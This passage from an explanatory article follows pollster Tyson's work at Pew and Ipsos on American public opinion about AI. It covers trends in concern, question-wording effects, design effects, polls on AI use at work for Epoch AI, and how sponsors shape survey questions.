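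His point about the meaning of "AI" holds up best. Pew kept asking the same question, but people probably had a different technology in mind when they answered it. The timing fits, since concern barely moved before ChatGPT appeared and jumped in the months after. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) provides some later evidence. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 7% named images and videos, 6% named generative AI or language models, and 8% named robots and science fiction. Pew had never asked this before, so there are no 2021 answers to compare, but few people could have named a chatbot like ChatGPT then.

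This changes what the trend means, though the concern is still real. Repeating a question cancels out its bias only if people keep understanding it the same way. The rise from 38% to 52% is good evidence that Americans felt worse about what they called AI in 2023 than about what they had called AI a few months earlier, but weaker evidence that they changed their minds about spam filters or facial recognition.

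Tyson kept reporting on AI after the 2023 survey. In one article, he wrote that Pew Research Center had found that 54% of Americans thought programs such as ChatGPT should credit the sources they rely on, while 14% thought they did not need to. On May 21, 2024, he took part in a Capitol Hill event on public opinion about AI, which featured a survey by Castro's center and the polling firm Public First. In his known public statements on AI from his years at Pew, he interprets survey results and gives no opinion of his own on AI risk or how to regulate AI.

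### Results published after Tyson left

Pew interviewed 5,023 people for the June 2025 survey while Tyson was still on staff, but published the results in September, two months after he joined Ipsos. Kennedy and Kikuchi were among the authors. In the survey, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high and 25% rated the benefits as high. Half expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better. Even so, 73% would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

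Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The overall change was modest because the parties moved in opposite directions. Lack of confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats. The obvious explanation is the return of a Republican president in 2025. The parties' opinions on whether the country is losing ground in science shifted in the same way.

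The national share of adults who were more concerned than excited was 52% in both 2023 and 2026 because changes in two age groups largely offset each other. In the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited, up from 42% in 2023. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share fell from 59% to 47% over the same period. Both changes are larger than chance would likely explain, even with the wider margins of error for single age groups. Some of the change among the young may come from turnover, because many people who were under 30 in 2023 have since turned 30, and new adults have joined the group.

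Worry about work has clearly grown. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. In 2021, only about 7% of all adults volunteered job loss as their main concern, but Pew asked that question only of people who were already more concerned than excited about AI, so the two figures cannot be used to measure how much the fear of job losses has grown since then.

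## Polling on AI and politics at Ipsos since July 2025

Tyson's employer, Ipsos, is a business whose shares have traded on the Paris stock exchange since 1999, and it reports having 5,000 clients (Ipsos, 2026). News organizations, companies and research groups order polls from it, so the paying client often chooses the subject. Ipsos also uses its polls to advise businesses. Its *9 questions companies should be asking after the midterms* (2026) came out the day after the November elections, in which Democrats retook Congress. To explain the result, Ipsos cited a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, in which 37% of Americans trusted Democrats more on the economy and 28% trusted Republicans more.

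Many Ipsos polls since July 2025 list Tyson as the contact, but this does not prove that he designed or wrote them. Ipsos (2025) listed Chris Jackson, another senior vice president, as the contact for an earlier edition of a survey for Google that now carries Tyson's name. There is better evidence of Tyson's involvement in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, because Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) lists him as an author. In that poll, 68% of respondents wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety and 61% for economic stability.

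### KnowledgePanel and the Reuters polls

Most of these polls use KnowledgePanel, which recruits its members from random samples of addresses, much as Pew does. For the August 2025 poll of 4,446 adults, Ipsos reports a design effect of 1.11, compared with about 2.25 for Pew's survey of December 2022. The effective sample size was therefore

$$4{,}446 / 1.11 \approx 4{,}000,$$

not far short of the 4,900 that Pew got from 11,004 interviews. This assumes that both organizations count every stage of their weighting in the design effect.

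A low design effect means that Ipsos hardly had to adjust the sample on the traits it uses for weighting. Like the margin of error, it doesn't show whether people who declined to join think differently from those who joined. Ipsos's press releases on its AI polls also omit the cumulative response rate, which Pew publishes.

Politics is again a large part of Tyson's job. Ipsos runs short political polls of roughly 1,270 people and longer ones of about 4,500 for Reuters, and Tyson is the contact for both. After the midterms, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,705 adults on KnowledgePanel from November 6 to 9. Of these, 32% approved of how Donald Trump was handling the presidency, down from 35% in June, and 25% approved of his handling of the economy, down from 29%. The fall in overall approval is close to what chance alone could produce, but the larger fall on the economy is less likely to be due to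 chance.

Pollsters can check their pre-election polls against the results. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), polls before the vote correctly showed Democrats ahead but generally understated their advantage. Americans don't vote on how worried they are about AI, so a similar error in an AI poll could go unnoticed.

### Tyson on AI as an election issue

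In April 2026, Tyson made his fullest public comments on AI since joining Ipsos, in Feiner's Verge article *AI backlash is coming for elections*. He said that when pollsters simply asked people what was on their minds, AI and data centers were not near the top of the list, "at least not yet." He thought an issue would need to be "a pretty acute or powerful concern" to break through, given how much else was going on. Yet over 60% of both Republicans and Democrats in Ipsos polling wanted the government to regulate AI.

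Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman whose group campaigns for AI safeguards, thought the issue mattered more to voters. He told Feiner that they may not bring up AI themselves but care a great deal once somebody connects it to prices or jobs. Both men could be right, since Carson was describing prompted answers and the other man unprompted ones.

A poll from June 2026 mostly supports Tyson. Ipsos (2026) asked 4,531 adults for the single most important factor in their vote for Congress, and 49% chose the cost of living. AI was not on the list, but only 9% chose "something else", which suggests that at most about 9% would have named AI. The true share could be higher, because people tend to pick from the options listed. Concern about the cost of living may also include some concern about AI, since 77% were concerned that AI's use of electricity could make power more expensive.

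In the same poll, 44% opposed building new data centers in the US and 21% supported it. Opposition rose to 57% for one in their own community, including majorities of both parties. Tyson told Feiner that ordinary Americans partly follow the positions of leaders they align with. If so, this agreement between the parties may not last once their leaders take clear and opposing sides.

Tyson has also continued to speak about his older subjects. Ipsos' *Political Perspectives* lists a March 2026 appearance on *Energy Switch* about public opinion on climate and energy, and one on C-SPAN in May about what it means to be American. In the announcement of his appointment, he called trustworthy polling "critical to navigating change with confidence." As he did at Pew, Tyson described public opinion in his remarks to Feiner without recommending policy.

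### Has concern risen since 2023?

In the June poll (June 3 to 8), Ipsos asked "How concerned are you, if at all" about several possible effects of AI. Among respondents, 73% were concerned about increased use of AI, 75% that it would eliminate jobs in some professions, and 53% that it could put them or someone in their household out of work. Democrats (61%) were more likely than Republicans (47%) to be concerned about job loss in their own household.

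Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) compares the 73% with 68% in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the five-point rise, since the margin of error for the change would be about three points even if the earlier poll had only 1,000 respondents. But the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026.

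The answer options could explain much of the difference. The Google survey used a third version of the question. Ipsos interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for that survey between September 22 and October 10, 2025. The question offered four answers, from purely excited to purely concerned, with no neutral option. The table shows the results for US adults and combines the two answers on each side of the Google question.

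| Survey | Answer options | Concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | Excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Which feeling is stronger, or equal | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Google/Ipsos, September–October 2025 | Which feeling is stronger | 66 | not offered | 33 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | How concerned, if at all | 73 | not offered | not offered |

Pew measures the balance between two feelings, while Reuters/Ipsos measures only one of them. Suppose that everybody who is more concerned than excited on Pew's question would also call themselves concerned on the Reuters one. The people who were concerned, but no more concerned than excited, would then make up

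$$68 - 52 = 16\% \text{ in 2023 and } 73 - 52 = 21\% \text{ in 2026.}$$

So both trends can be right if about 5% of Americans began to feel some concern without it outweighing their excitement.

Most of these people would have to be among those who tell Pew they feel both equally, because the "more excited" group was too small and shrank by only a point. This is plausible. If everyone who answered "equally" had been concerned in 2023, the Reuters figure would have been about 88% instead of 68%. Many people apparently choose "equally" when they feel little of either, and they can become more worried (and more excited) without changing their answer.

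Dates could also matter, because Reuters gives only the year of its earlier poll. If Ipsos conducted it in the spring, part of the jump that Pew found by August 2023 may have come afterward. The Reuters rise would then include that part, but Pew's trend from August would not. The end date matters less, because both organizations polled in June 2026.

Question order, which Tyson warned about in 2013, is another possible explanation. In June 2026, the questions about concern came right after a series about data centers, including whether people would want one nearby. That series may have made respondents more worried than whatever came before the question in 2023.

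Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) also reported that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in daily life and education. Worry about AI has probably spread somewhat since 2023 without much change in the balance between worry and excitement.

### Asking what people do with AI

Questions about behavior can reveal changes that questions about feelings do not. Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023) found that about one in six Americans had ever used a generative AI program. By March 2026, half had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), a poll of 2,021 adults by Alveena Siddiqi and Scott Gardner for the research group Epoch AI. The two questions are worded differently, but the growth is far too large for wording alone to explain.

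In the June poll, 40% of respondents said that using AI regularly described them at least somewhat well, and 73% were concerned about its increased use. At least 13% were therefore both regular users and concerned, and the overlap was probably larger.

Epoch AI's next poll, which lists Tyson and Ryan Tully as contacts, covered AI use at work in detail. Between July 10 and 19, 2026, Ipsos screened 1,747 adults to find 1,106 who were employed, then removed three for poor-quality answers. The poll included ten common tasks, such as analyzing data, reading documents and maintaining records. For each task they performed, workers said whether they used AI, how much of the task it did, whether it saved time and how heavily they edited the output.

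Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that, for 20% of workers, AI does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team previously gave to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task, analyzing data, applied to only 7.1% of workers. The 20% does not measure lost jobs, since the coworker may still be employed and doing other work. A separate figure from March, also 20%, is the share of employed AI users who said AI had taken over tasks they used to do themselves.

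Workers used 66% of the AI output with minor edits or none, but only 6% unchanged. They reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% where it did most or all of it. About one task in six took longer than before. Epoch AI notes that people may hand more of a task to AI when they are trying to save time, or that AI may be doing the tasks that suit it best. The survey can't distinguish these explanations from a real gain in speed.

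Epoch AI (2026) also asked the 469 respondents who used AI for work whether each service was free, paid for by their employer or paid for personally. In March, half of this group had relied entirely on free services or personal subscriptions, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

All these answers depend on people noticing and remembering that they used AI, and many do not. In the Google survey, 16% of Americans were not sure whether they had used an AI tool in the past year. That share fell to 7% when the question named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and mentioned generating images, video or audio. Another 29% answered no to the first, broader question, but some of them had probably used AI without knowing it, in a map or a spam filter. Only about half of the people in Pew's awareness test recognized a spam filter as AI.

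Even questions about generative AI are sensitive to this. In the Google survey, 40% of Americans said they had used it in the past year. In a March poll on the same panel five months later, 50% said they had used an AI service in the past week. Use may have grown quickly, but the March poll also gave results for Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI, and a longer list of services may have reminded people of ones they had used.

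Epoch AI has since made its questions more precise. Its October 2026 poll, described in *Polling on AI usage* (2026), defined "AI service" at the start and asked about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". Epoch AI warns that such changes can affect comparisons with the earlier polls. The list of services also included a fictitious one, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to use it. This check catches careless respondents but not people who forget which services they used.

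### Sponsors and their questions

Google sells AI tools, which is a reason to check its survey for a sponsor's influence. One question offered only three answers. In the US, 9% said they were already using AI a lot, 57% said they were open to doing more with it but wanted more confidence in how to use it, and 33% said they were not open to more AI even with more confidence. The 57% figure is clearly useful to Google, but that answer presented a lack of confidence as the obstacle, and no answer was specific to people who were open to AI but worried about privacy or jobs.

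Other results were less favorable to Google. Most Americans (58%) trusted AI only a little or not at all to give accurate information. Only 33% leaned toward excitement, the lowest share in the 21 countries, compared with 80% in Nigeria. That ranking is shaky, because Ipsos used KnowledgePanel only in the US. Elsewhere it used other online panels and river sampling, which recruits people while they browse the web and can easily overrepresent people keen on technology.

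A sponsor can have the opposite interest. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* reports on a poll for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group. Two-thirds of workers expected AI to make the worker experience worse, by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, rather than better, by freeing up time and helping with harder work. Each answer combined several predictions, so neither fit a worker who expected both job losses and less drudgery. Asked about their own jobs, nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them. Groundwork Collaborative (2026) instead highlighted low-wage workers, 10% of whom expected AI to replace their jobs, compared with 5% of high-wage workers.

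Published question wording lets outsiders find such problems. It also lets them check polls by news organizations, which have no AI to sell but want a strong headline. The Reuters headline said half of Americans "fear" a job loss in their household, but the question used a milder word, asking how concerned they were, if at all. Epoch AI goes further than most sponsors by publishing its full questionnaire and the individual answers, so other researchers can redo the analysis.

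Publication reveals less about what a sponsor leaves out. A topline normally shows the questions Ipsos asked, not those a client rejected beforehand, and a client may delay some results. The June topline for Reuters marks one question as "held for future release". To measure the effect of a sponsor's wording, Ipsos could give that wording to a random half of the sample and a neutral version to the other half, as Pew did when it changed its energy question in 2024.
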